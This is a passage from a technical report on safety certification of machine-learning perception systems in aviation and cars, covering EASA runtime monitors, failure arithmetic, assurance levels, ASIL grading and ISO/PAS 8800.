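A precise format would also make it easier to qualify a code generator, a tool that turns the description into source code. As with any criterion 1 tool, a team that qualifies the generator can reduce its checks of the generated code. Otherwise, the team must verify that code, which is fairly practical for neural networks because the code consists mostly of short loops and the weights are constants that a script can compare one by one.

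Parallel processing makes the generator's task harder. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) extended another exchange format, NNEF, to also describe how the calculation is divided among processors. The generated code uses barriers, points where each part waits until the data it needs have arrived. Engineers can then trace each change made for speed and show that it preserves the model's meaning.

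### Graphics processors

Developers usually train networks on graphics processors, which carry out thousands of calculations at once, and often want to use them in the vehicle too. EASA considers its existing hardware guidance sufficient for custom chips and programmable logic chips (FPGAs), and has separate guidance for multi-core processors. It has no guidance that covers the specific features of graphics processors and other AI accelerators, and says this still has to be developed.

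One difficulty is that engineers have to show the longest time a calculation can take, not just the average. This is easier on a simple processor, because most neural networks perform the same operations for every image. On a graphics processor, many calculations compete for the same memory, and the delay depends on what else is running. EASA describes these interference mechanisms as very complex. If a camera delivers 30 images per second, the network has 33 milliseconds to process each one. An average of 20 milliseconds does not show that the network meets this limit if another program can occasionally push the time to 50.

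The order of additions can also vary between runs, and computers round after each one. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. Whether a frozen network gives repeatable results therefore depends on whether its implementation fixes the order of the calculation. Developers can often force a fixed order, but this usually slows the calculation.

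Until guidance for graphics processors exists, a manufacturer who wants to use one must agree with the authority on the evidence required for that project. The manufacturer can instead run a smaller or less precise network on an FPGA. This avoids the gap in the hardware guidance but usually requires more changes to the trained model, and each change needs its own evidence under LM-06 or IMP-04.

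## Monitors, redundancy and fallback for errors that remain

Testing cannot rule out rare errors in a camera-based function, so other parts of the system must prevent any remaining errors from causing an accident.

In its Issue 2 guidance on safety risk mitigation, EASA assumes that "the 'AI black box' may not always be opened to a sufficient extent", and that some applicants will therefore only partly meet the objectives for explainability and learning assurance.

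### EASA's two objectives

Under SRM-01, the applicant first plans the work for all the other objectives, then decides whether that work covers explainability and learning assurance well enough. If not, the applicant needs an extra layer of protection to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. In making this decision, the applicant also considers any in-service experience and the constituent's criticality and authority.

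Under SRM-02, the applicant puts that protection in place. EASA suggests monitoring the constituent's output and, if it is unacceptable, disabling the AI-based system and switching to a traditional backup. Where relevant, users may also be able to switch off a function whose wrong outputs distract them. The safety assessment also covers these protections and may require them to be independent of the constituent.

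A monitor can make up for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, but not for a missing safety assessment or weak information security. EASA gives no figure for how much protection is enough, and instead asks for a strategy in proportion to the "residual risk/unknown". This is hard to apply because the applicant needs the monitor where the risk is hard to estimate. Safety risk mitigation is nevertheless moving towards regulation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article, lists it among the key elements of the framework proposed in NPA 2025-07.

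### Checking the inputs

The simplest monitor checks whether the system is inside its ODD. Before an image reaches the network, conventional software compares the aircraft's distance, altitude and attitude with the declared ranges, and may also check the image's brightness and contrast. If a value is out of range, the system withholds the network's output. The rules are explicit, so engineers can verify this software in the usual way.

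Such a monitor can detect a violation only if the system measures the relevant condition, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. An aircraft without a visibility sensor cannot check directly for fog. Preprocessing can also hide a violation. Cima and colleagues give the example of a very dark image that software brightens to a standard level. The brightened image then passes a brightness check, but it may contain less information than one taken in good light.

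A second kind of monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data, whether or not they break a written limit. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, too many for most statistical tests, so the monitor first reduces the image to a few numbers. It can do this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image differs from those in the training set.

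If the reduced numbers are unusual, the image is unusual. However, the test can miss an unusual image whose numbers are ordinary, such as one with a cow on the runway, because the cow hardly changes the average brightness.

A third kind of monitor checks the model itself, for example by comparing its internal values with those recorded when its outputs were correct. Developers can also use the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, but these estimates get worse when inputs differ from the training data. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system for automating mission-critical engineering, notes that an independent check matters most in those cases.

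### How well the detectors work

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested all three kinds on a network that finds runways. The network was wrong 20.2% of the time on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways not used in training. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. The second measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges in each image, and rejected images with extreme values. The third compared values in the network's last layer with those from correct detections in training.

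The researchers report errors caught and correct outputs rejected as shares of all images. Converted into detection and false-alarm rates, their results are:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model's internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
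| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Rejecting images at random would leave the error rate among accepted images at 20.2%, and the unfamiliar-image detector is barely better than that. Together, the three monitors catch about half the errors, but largely because they reject two in five images.

The comparison is slightly biased against the first monitor, which is supposed to reject images from outside the declared conditions even when the network is right. The network was also small, and the researchers deliberately used a simple detector for unfamiliar images. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors of this kind make a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

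They then degraded the images. In medium fog, the unfamiliar-image detector caught 76% of the network's errors but also rejected 79% of its correct outputs, so it was detecting fog rather than errors. That is acceptable if fog lies outside the ODD and the aircraft can do without the function. Medium frosted blur was more worrying because the network's error rate rose to 39% and the detector caught only 16% of those errors.

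Research on driving usually reports a different measure, the share of normal inputs that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalies. According to *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, a perfect detector scores 0% and an uninformative one about 95%.

False-positive rates depend heavily on the scene. The detector in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) had the lowest average rate over five sets of road images, although other methods did well on particular sets. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which uses laser scans, found that two earlier methods flagged tree trunks in forests as unfamiliar objects. A carmaker therefore cannot assume that a rate measured in cities will hold on country roads.

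Even a low rate of false rejections can be too high. If a camera takes 30 images per second and the detector wrongly rejects 1% of them, it rejects 18 good images a minute. Requiring several rejections in a row helps less than it seems to, because successive images are similar.

### Bounding the output with a conventional checker

A conventional program can sometimes check the network's answer directly. For example, if a landing system knows its position from GPS and has a map of the airport, the program can calculate where the runway should appear in the image. If the network has instead picked out a parallel road 300 metres away, its output will differ from the calculated position by about three degrees at a distance of three nautical miles, and the program will reject it.

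The checker's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of its own data. A sideways GPS error of 20 metres can shift the predicted direction by 0.2 degrees, or about 10 pixels for a camera with 50 pixels per degree. The checker can therefore rule out large errors but cannot confirm that the network is accurate to three pixels. If someone jams the GPS signal, the system loses the check.

Collision avoidance allows a much stricter check, because a table defines the correct advice. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built such a check for two simplified systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every point of a grid of inputs and stored each point where a network disagreed with the original table. In operation, the software rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and uses the network's answer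 only if that point is not among those stored.

| System | Grid points where the networks were right | Size of networks and exceptions together |
|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
| VCAS | 97.77% | 223 MiB |

A system based only on tables would need at least 4 GiB. A worse network would make the list of exceptions longer, but the combined answer would still match the table at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues argue that this makes the generalisation gap zero, which is stronger than the statistical bound that LM-04 requires.

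The argument holds only at the grid points. Between them, the answer depends on rounding. An earlier version by other researchers proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. The list could also grow much longer in a real product. Each HCAS subsystem has 53,792 grid points, while the full operating range of ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion. Even a perfect match with the table would not establish that the table's advice prevents collisions.

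### Switching to a simpler function

A checker that rejects an output needs something to put in its place. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from 2001, a complex component controls the system only while a simpler, verified one stands ready. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, applies the same idea. Cima and colleagues describe its 2017 edition, which EASA does not recognise as a means of compliance:

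1. A complex function, such as a neural network, controls the aircraft.
2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's state with safe limits.
3. If the aircraft gets too close to a limit, a switch disconnects the complex function.
4. A recovery function takes control and restores safety.

Engineers develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to a high level of assurance, so the complex function does not have to reach that level. In one of the standard's examples, the complex function is a human pilot, and the recovery function takes over to keep the aircraft from flying into the ground.

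Cima and colleagues also describe a taxiing system in which a network finds the centreline. A monitor stops the aircraft if GPS and inertial sensors show it too far from the line, if a conventional vision program disagrees with the network, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar. The system's designers did not trust the autoencoder enough to rely on it for safety.

The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. Suppose the aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second, braking starts after half a second and slows it by 2 metres per second every second. It then needs

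10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 2) = 30 metres

to stop. If it is heading five degrees away from the centreline, it drifts another 2.6 metres sideways in that distance. If its wheels leave the pavement at 8 metres and GPS may be wrong by 2, the monitor must brake by the time the measured deviation reaches 3.4 metres. If normal steering sometimes wanders that far, the monitor will also stop aircraft that were in no danger.

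### When the model and the monitor fail together

Suppose a model errs once in 1,000 demands and its monitor misses one error in 100. If the two fail independently, the rate of undetected errors is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of the model's errors have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, such as dirt on a shared camera. The monitor misses all of those and 1% of the rest:

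1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109,

or about 11 in 100,000. A better monitor would barely help. Even if it caught every error without a shared cause, 10 in 100,000 would remain. To bring the total down to 2 in 100,000, the developers would have to cut the shared fraction from a tenth to about a hundredth.

Developers therefore have to measure the monitor on inputs where the model is wrong, because its performance on other inputs is little evidence of whether the two fail from shared causes. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 100 model errors, it must catch all of 300 such errors. A model that errs once in 1,000 demands will produce 300 errors in about 300,000 demands.

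The same arithmetic applies to redundant channels, which perform the same task in parallel. Two identical copies of a frozen network protect against a broken computer but not against an error in the weights, since both copies give the same wrong answer to the same image. *GURU* cites similar experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is faults shared by every copy of the software, and the established defence is design diversity.

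Dissimilar channels might use different sensors, training data and algorithms. If each channel errs once in 1,000 demands and they fail independently, both err on the same demand once in a million. If a tenth of one channel's errors also affect the other, both err together about 100 times in a million. Two networks that share a camera may fail on the same hazy image, so pairing a camera with radar is usually better.

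When two channels disagree, comparing them does not show which one is wrong. The system can either switch to a fallback or use a third channel and take the majority answer. A majority vote keeps the function running after a single error, but it gives the wrong answer when two channels make the same mistake.

### Where no simpler check or safe fallback exists

These arrangements work best when a physical measurement or a reference table can show that an output is unsafe, and much less well for perception. To check whether a camera system has missed a pedestrian or another aircraft, the monitor itself has to detect the pedestrian or aircraft. That may take a program as complex as the network. Cima and colleagues argue that developers would then probably get a more reliable system by putting the complexity into the main function. They also object to using such a monitor to justify a lower assurance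 level for the network.

Their argument is persuasive for a second camera program doing the same job, but less so for a different sensor, because in fog radar can detect an obstacle that no camera program could, however well the developers built it.

The fallback can be harder to design than the monitor. A taxiing aircraft can brake to a standstill, but stopping on a runway in use is dangerous, as is stopping a car on a motorway. The mechanism that switches to the fallback can also fail. Even a perfect monitor only detects that the main function has failed, so an aircraft that cannot land safely without that function still needs it to work.

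False alarms then become a safety problem too. If a landing system errs on one approach in 1,000 and its monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. Each false alarm may make the crew abandon the landing and try again, and a crew used to false alarms may respond more slowly to a real one.

The pilot is a reasonable fallback for a landing aid used in daylight and good visibility, because the pilot can see the runway. EASA warned in its September 2026 paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

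This fallback is unavailable in some of the operations covered by EASA's Proposed Issue 03, where the human may be remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft allows an independent "operational oversight system" to replace a watchful human. For a camera-based function, that system would have to detect what the network missed, with no pilot to look out of the window.

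## How rigour is graded by criticality and autonomy

EASA grades the required evidence on two scales. Criticality reflects how much harm a failure could do, and autonomy reflects how much the system decides and does without a person. A landing aid needs less evidence than a system that lands the aircraft itself, because the aid's errors are less dangerous when the pilot can see the runway. Carmakers use a single grade, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which takes account of both criticality and autonomy.

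### From the effect of a failure to a DAL

Safety engineers classify each way a function can fail by its worst effect, and this classification sets the development assurance level (DAL). *DesCert* (2022), which describes a method for building assurance arguments, lists the level usually assigned to each effect. The table adds the acceptable failure rates for large aeroplanes and the number of objectives in DO-178C, the software standard.

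| Worst effect | Meaning | DAL | Acceptable rate per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a severely overloaded crew | B | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew | C | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
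| Minor | Slightly smaller margins or slightly more work | D | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | E | No limit | 0 |

Engineers calculate these rates mainly from hardware failures. Authorities set no failure rate for errors in conventional software and rely on the DAL instead. A neural network errs at a measurable rate even when nothing has broken, so the calculation should include its errors too.

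The number of objectives drops by far the most between DAL C and DAL D. At DAL D, a team no longer has to review source code against detailed requirements or measure structural coverage, the tasks that make least sense for a neural network. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that a learned component can meet the DAL D objectives despite major incompatibilities between machine learning and conventional development.

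DAL C is harder to meet than DAL D. For their runway sign classifier, Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 objectives that apply at DAL C but not at DAL D. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the model instead of the executable code. They justified the other five by the system's use of two dissimilar networks, so those five depend on the networks not making the same mistake.

### From assistance to full autonomy

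EASA defines the AI levels by who makes decisions, who carries them out and who can intervene. The levels start at 1 in Issue 2 of the Concept Paper, and EASA's September 2026 paper adds Level 0 for automation that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Who can override | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
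| 0 | No decision involved | Not applicable | Software sorts recorded landing data |
| 1A: augmentation | The human | Not applicable | A display shows the runway's position |
| 1B: assistance with decisions | The human, with advice | The human can ignore the advice | The system suggests abandoning the landing |
| 2A: cooperation | The system can select and carry out actions to help the human reach a goal | The human, at any time | An autopilot follows the detected runway while the pilot watches |
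| 2B: collaboration | Human and system pursue a shared goal and divide the work | The human, at any time | Pilot and system replan an approach together |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | The system | A human at a distance | A remote supervisor oversees the landing |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | The system | Nobody | The aircraft lands with no human involved |

The largest change in responsibility comes between Levels 2B and 3A. At Level 2, the human keeps full oversight and remains accountable. At Level 3, the system has full authority, so EASA expects to have to rethink accountability.

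In aircraft maintenance, autonomy can conflict with existing law, which requires a human to sign before an aircraft is released to service. A Level 2 system could do some of the work if a human still signed it off. At Level 3, aircraft would instead stay in service until a system found a reason to withdraw them. EASA says this would require major changes to the rules.

A system with a low AI level can still be highly critical. For example, a Level 1A display can be safety-critical if pilots rely on it and cannot easily tell when it is wrong. The two scales are partly linked because the crew's ability to notice and correct an error affects how severe that error is. Removing the pilot therefore raises the AI level and can also raise the DAL.

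### How the scales change the objectives

Chapter D of Issue 2 lists every objective in a table, with one set of markings for the assurance level and another for the AI level. At each assurance level, the applicant must satisfy the objective with independent checking, must satisfy it but does not need independent checking, or may choose whether to satisfy it.

Between DAL C and DAL D, EASA appears to make several of the most demanding objectives optional:

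| Objective | DAL C | DAL D | What a DAL D applicant may omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-03 | Required | Optional | Qualifying the training environment for the credit claimed |
| LM-04 | Required | Optional | A bound on the gap between results in training and in operation |
| LM-16 | Required | Optional | Confirming that the tests of the trained model were complete |
| EXP-05 | Required | Optional | A monitor that checks whether inputs are within the declared conditions |

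This resembles conventional practice, because DO-178C does not require structural coverage at DAL D either, and LM-16 helps make up for the loss of that coverage. The applicant must still define the operating conditions, keep three separate data sets, and test performance, stability and robustness. At DAL D, an assessor will therefore see test results, but may see much less evidence that the results hold for other inputs.

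Higher AI levels mainly add human factors objectives, while the amount of evidence about data and training depends mainly on the DAL. A Level 2B system must be able to share its understanding of the situation (HF-03), suggest a better strategy and respond if the pilot rejects it (HF-05), and change how it and the pilot divide the tasks (HF-09). A display that only shows the runway's position suggests no strategy, so HF-05 doesn't apply to it.

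The two scales also meet in SRM-01, because EASA considers extra protection more likely to be necessary as either one rises.

### What EASA will not yet accept

Issue 2 also limits how critical a learned component may be. EASA sets separate limits for aircraft and air traffic systems because the two fields grade software differently. Air traffic systems use software assurance levels (SWAL) or assurance levels (AL), and in both, level 1 is for the most critical software.

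| Scale | Levels accepted for supervised learning | Level accepted for unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| DAL, for aircraft | C and D | D |
| SWAL, for air traffic systems | 3 and 4 | 4 |
| AL, for air traffic systems | 4 and 5 | 5 |

EASA limits supervised learning more strictly for air traffic suppliers than for aircraft manufacturers, even for software it otherwise treats as comparable. Its table of objectives places DAL C in the same column as SWAL 2 and AL 3, but EASA accepts supervised learning at DAL C and excludes it at the other two levels.

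EASA says it excludes the highest levels because it has little experience of its guidance in operation and because ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at those levels do not exist yet. For unsupervised learning, a further reason is that LM-04 is difficult to meet. Limiting the technique to DAL D largely avoids this difficulty if LM-04 is optional there.

The time needed for testing is another reason for a limit at DAL C. A fleet of 100 aircraft could demonstrate the required rate for major failures in about a year, but would need a century for hazardous ones.

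EASA also bars applicants from lowering the assurance level of items within an AI/ML constituent. In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes use two independent DAL C components for a function that would otherwise need DAL B, because the function fails only if both do. The ban is sensible while engineers cannot reliably show that two networks' errors are independent. It also limits the use of arguments like the one Dmitriev and colleagues made from their two networks.

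EASA plans to revisit these restrictions as experience grows. But experience at DAL C may provide little evidence about DAL A, because pilots correct errors that would otherwise cause an accident. To learn from those cases, operators would have to record the network's errors as well as accidents and incidents.

### What the 2025 and 2026 proposals change

The proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, cover Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA told Halldale that the proposal would initially limit criticality and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service.

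Proposed Issue 03 adds Level 3. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposal also allows off-the-shelf models, including large language models, under strict criticality limits and after careful performance evaluation.

The draft also changes how applicants would demonstrate generalisation. Christensen and colleagues report that it splits LM-04 into one objective for a theoretical bound set in advance (S-LM-06) and another for a bound established afterwards by testing the finished model (SU-LM-14). They say theoretical bounds are still too loose for large networks to meet S-LM-06.

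### Credit for a net safety benefit

Safety assessments normally cover the effects of a system's failures and give no credit for the accidents it prevents. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 would let an applicant lower the assurance level by one grade for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide each case. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions and could not take the assurance level below a set minimum.

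EASA's announcement of the draft does not mention this reduction, so this report relies on the essay for the details. In September 2026, EASA wrote that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, but also that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The two statements are compatible if the expectation concerns the total risk of flying rather than the rigour applied to each component.

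One precedent is FAA advisory circular AC 23.1309-1E (2011), which accepts DAL C for the smallest piston aircraft even where a failure could be catastrophic. Strict requirements had made modern instruments too expensive for many owners, who kept flying without them.

A calculation shows both the appeal of the idea and its main weakness. Suppose small aircraft have ten landing accidents a year, and a landing aid would prevent four of them. At DAL C the aid's own errors would cause 0.1 accidents a year, and at DAL D they would cause one. Suppose also that the extra evidence for DAL C delays the aid by three years. Over ten years, the totals are:

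DAL C: 3 × 10 + 7 × 6.1 = 72.7 accidents

DAL D: 10 × 7 = 70 accidents

The lower level saves lives because the aid arrives sooner. But if the DAL D version causes two accidents a year instead of one, its total rises to 80 and the delay would have been worthwhile. The decision depends on the aid's error rate, and a DAL D applicant may have less evidence about that rate.

Pilots may also change their behaviour. If the aid halves the risk of each landing in poor light but pilots attempt twice as many, the number of accidents stays the same. The essay reports that the draft also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to collect data. These would help measure how often the aid makes errors, but not how pilots would behave once they relied on it.

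The case for reducing rigour is strongest when the alternative is very dangerous. A system that lands a small aircraft after its only pilot has collapsed would be valuable even if it failed once in 100 landings. Its developers would still need strong evidence that it could not take control from a healthy pilot, since that failure would endanger flights that were otherwise safe.

### How carmakers set an ASIL

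ISO 26262 bases the ASIL on three ratings for each hazardous event, which combines a malfunction with a driving situation:

- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E1 (a very rare driving situation) to E4 (one that makes up more than 10% of driving time). It describes how often the situation occurs, not how often the system fails.
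- Controllability runs from C1 (at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm) through C2 (at least 90%) to C3 (fewer than 90%).

The standard lists the combinations in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management (QM).

Suppose a fault makes a lane-keeping system steer the car out of its lane on a motorway. A crash could be fatal (S3), and motorway driving is common (E4). If the steering motor is so weak that almost every driver can hold the wheel straight (C1), the three ratings add up to 8 and the function needs ASIL B. With no driver, nobody can correct the steering, so controllability becomes C3, the total rises to 10 and the function needs ASIL D.

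Autonomy therefore affects the automotive grade through controllability. This is simpler than EASA's two scales, but it gives the highest class, C3, both to a car whose driver usually reacts too late and to a car with no driver, although they need different evidence about handovers and fallback.

A team can also underestimate exposure by defining situations too narrowly. Dividing "motorway driving" into situations such as "motorway driving in rain at dusk near a junction" can make each one look rare and lower its ASIL. ISO 26262 warns against dividing situations this finely.

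### What a higher ASIL can demand of a network

A higher ASIL improves protection against hardware faults. For example, a fault could flip the highest exponent bit of a weight stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, changing it from 0.0312 to about 10³⁷, which could ruin every output. Error-correcting memory can repair such a fault. For ASIL D hardware, ISO 26262 sets a target of covering at least 99% of the faults that could otherwise directly cause a dangerous failure.

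The ASIL has much less effect on how rigorously developers must check that the network learned the right behaviour. For ASIL D software, ISO 26262 highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage, which reveals almost nothing about a neural network. The standard doesn't set a number of training images or an acceptable rate of missed pedestrians. ISO 21448, which covers such misses, has no ASIL scale and leaves developers to justify their own acceptance criteria.

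ISO 26262 also permits decomposition, which splits a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent components so that one or both can be developed at a lower level. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one at ASIL D and one at QM. For example, a carmaker could develop a network to QM if a conventional ASIL D monitor could prevent every dangerous output by itself.

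EASA's ban on lowering levels inside the constituent is more restrictive. For perception, the practical difference may be smaller than it looks, because a carmaker can justify reducing the network to QM only if it has a monitor that can meet the safety requirement on its own.

### One runway detector, two grades

The same network can need very different evidence depending on whether a pilot or an autopilot uses its output. The visual landing system that the FAA and Daedalean flight-tested could guide either one, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023). The comparison below assumes that the pilot aid works only in daylight and good visibility, and that the automatic system lands in fog.

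| | Pilot aid | Automatic landing |
|---|---|---|
| Likely result of a wrong runway position | The pilot notices and corrects the approach, with more work and less margin | The aircraft touches down beside the runway |
| Severity and DAL | Major, DAL C | Catastrophic, DAL A |
| AI level | 1A | 2A with a supervising pilot, 3B with no human |
| Accepted under Issue 2 | Yes | No |
| Failure-free hours needed to show the acceptable rate | 300,000 | 3 billion |
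| Coverage of the surrounding conventional code | Every statement | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| Qualification of the training framework, if the applicant relies on it fully | TQL-3 | TQL-1 |
| Evidence about people | Pilots notice wrong guidance in time | A supervising pilot can take over in time, or the system is safe without one |

The applicant would have to defend the assumption that the pilot aid is DAL C. In EASA's trial, the landing system could contribute to hazardous failures. If wrong guidance alone could cause a hazardous failure on a large aeroplane, the aid would need DAL B and EASA would not yet accept it. Simulator trials could support a lower severity classification by showing that pilots reliably notice wrong guidance, including when they are tired or have come to trust the display.

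Letting the autopilot follow the same guidance in daylight falls between the two cases. A small aircraft flying at 35 metres per second on a normal three-degree approach takes about 16 seconds to descend the last 30 metres. If the autopilot drifts sideways from the centreline at two metres per second, it reaches the edge of a 20-metre-wide runway in five seconds. The applicant would have to show that a supervising pilot can notice and correct the drift within those five seconds.

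The system was also considered as a possible backup for when GPS fails. In that use, it would lose the GPS check on the network's output just when the pilot most needed the guidance.

A manufacturer can still use a runway detector during automatic landings if the detector has little authority. Conventional equipment developed to DAL A could guide the aircraft, while the network compares the runway position it detects with the expected position and alerts the crew to abandon the landing if they differ. A false alarm would lead to a second approach. If the network missed an error, this would matter only if the conventional guidance had also failed, and that guidance would have to meet the catastrophic failure target without credit for the network.

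## ISO/PAS 8800: the AI safety lifecycle for road vehicles

An ASIL does little to ensure that a network has learned the right behaviour. ISO addressed this gap in *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), which applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers any vehicle function and any kind of AI, though most of it concerns machine learning.

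### Three sources of risk

Suppose a car fails to stop at a stop sign. A memory fault may have changed one of the network's weights, which is a random hardware error. A programmer may have swapped two coordinates in the software that prepares the images, which is a systematic error. Or everything may have worked as built, but the network missed the sign because leaves covered half of it and the training data contained few such signs. ISO calls this third kind of failure an output insufficiency.

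Developers using PAS 8800 have to address hardware errors, systematic errors and output insufficiencies, because any of these can create unreasonable risk. PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for hardware and systematic errors, and extends ISO 21448 for output insufficiencies. ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on the vehicle's awareness of its surroundings, but PAS 8800 also covers other functions, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

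The older standards still apply outside the network. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain that PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the trained model, while ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function and all conventional software. A program that resizes camera images therefore falls under ISO 26262 even if it is part of the AI system.

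A component without an ASIL can still need the full AI safety lifecycle. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, give the example of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on motorways. If its detector mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway, drivers may let go where the system can't steer safely.

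The researchers, at the chip maker Qualcomm, rate this hazard S2, E2 and C2. Under ISO 26262, that rating requires only ordinary quality management, partly because the situation is rare. ISO 21448 does not include exposure at this step, so the same hazard requires an assessment of the remaining risk.

### The lifecycle

Vehicle engineers analyse the hazards under the older standards, because PAS 8800 does not cover this work. They then pass safety requirements down to the AI system's developers.

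| Stage | What the developers do | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Refine the vehicle engineers' requirements into measurable properties | Each property traces to a vehicle requirement or a possible cause of error |
| Design and training | Choose a type of model, an architecture and protective measures | The measures are effective in combination |
| Data sets | Specify, collect, analyse, check and maintain data | Each data requirement traces to a safety requirement |
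| Verification and validation | Test the components, the whole AI system and the system in the vehicle | Every component test has a pass/fail criterion |
| Safety analysis | Trace errors to the requirements, the data or the model | The risk of violating a safety requirement is low enough |
| Assurance argument | Connect claims about safety to evidence from the other stages | The evidence supports the claims |
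| Operation | Monitor the system, collect field data and retrain if necessary | Every modified system goes through approval again |

Developers are expected to go through these stages repeatedly. If the AI system misses a requirement, or meets it only in some conditions, they must tell the vehicle engineers, who can restrict where the function operates or add another sensor.

The data sets have a lifecycle of their own, which includes a safety analysis. Developers ask which gaps in the data could lead the system to violate a safety requirement, what caused each gap and how to close it. For a stop-sign detector, they might find that the data include too few half-hidden signs because the test drivers collected all their images in winter, when the trees were bare.

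ISO leaves the choice of design and training measures to the project. Its August 2024 draft lists options including redundancy, saliency maps, altered copies of training data, and calibration of the model's confidence.

Developers periodically re-evaluate the assurance argument during operation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes the lifecycle as including "continuous learning and adaptation". The manufacturer has to re-approve a modified system before releasing it, so this should not mean that a car changes its own weights on the road.

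Refining a requirement into numbers is harder than it looks in the table. For the motorway detector, Abbaspour and colleagues require at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The detector must also update its confidence score at least five times a second. If it classifies the road five times a second too, it produces 180,000 results in ten hours. The 99% requirement would allow 1,800 of these to be wrong, but the second requirement allows only one.

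The researchers present their figures as a proof of concept and propose comparing test results with a vehicle-level target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 kilometres per hour, one false classification every ten hours equals one per 1,000 kilometres. The car would therefore meet the target only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications led to an undesired event.

### The BSI stop-sign detector

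The British standards body BSI published a longer example in January 2025. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows a camera-based stop-sign detector through one pass of the lifecycle. It covers output insufficiencies but not hardware faults.

A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction without stopping. One that detects a sign where there is none may brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision. The vehicle engineers start from a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, for which Hawkins gives no figure, and arrive at three requirements:

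- SR1: the network detects a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the network does not report a stop sign where there is none. The wording is ambiguous, but the intention seems to be that this holds in more than 99% of such frames.
- SR3: the reported position is within 1.2 metres of the true one.

The 80-metre figure assumes a particular top speed and braking performance. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 77 metres to stop from 20 metres per second and 117 metres from 25 metres per second.

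The 95% requirement is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a network can meet it and still miss some signs completely. At 20 metres per second, a camera taking 30 images per second records 120 frames of a sign over the last 80 metres. If the network misses six scattered frames, or 5% of them, the car still stops. But a network that detected 19 signs in every frame and a twentieth, half-hidden sign in none would also reach 95%. At that rate, a car that passed 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles would miss five of them completely. Hawkins notes that the system architect can specify how many detections each sign needs, but SR1 doesn't specify a number.

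SR2 also relies on later software that combines frames, since an error rate of 1% would allow 18 false stop signs a minute.

### From 95% of frames to a score of 0.90

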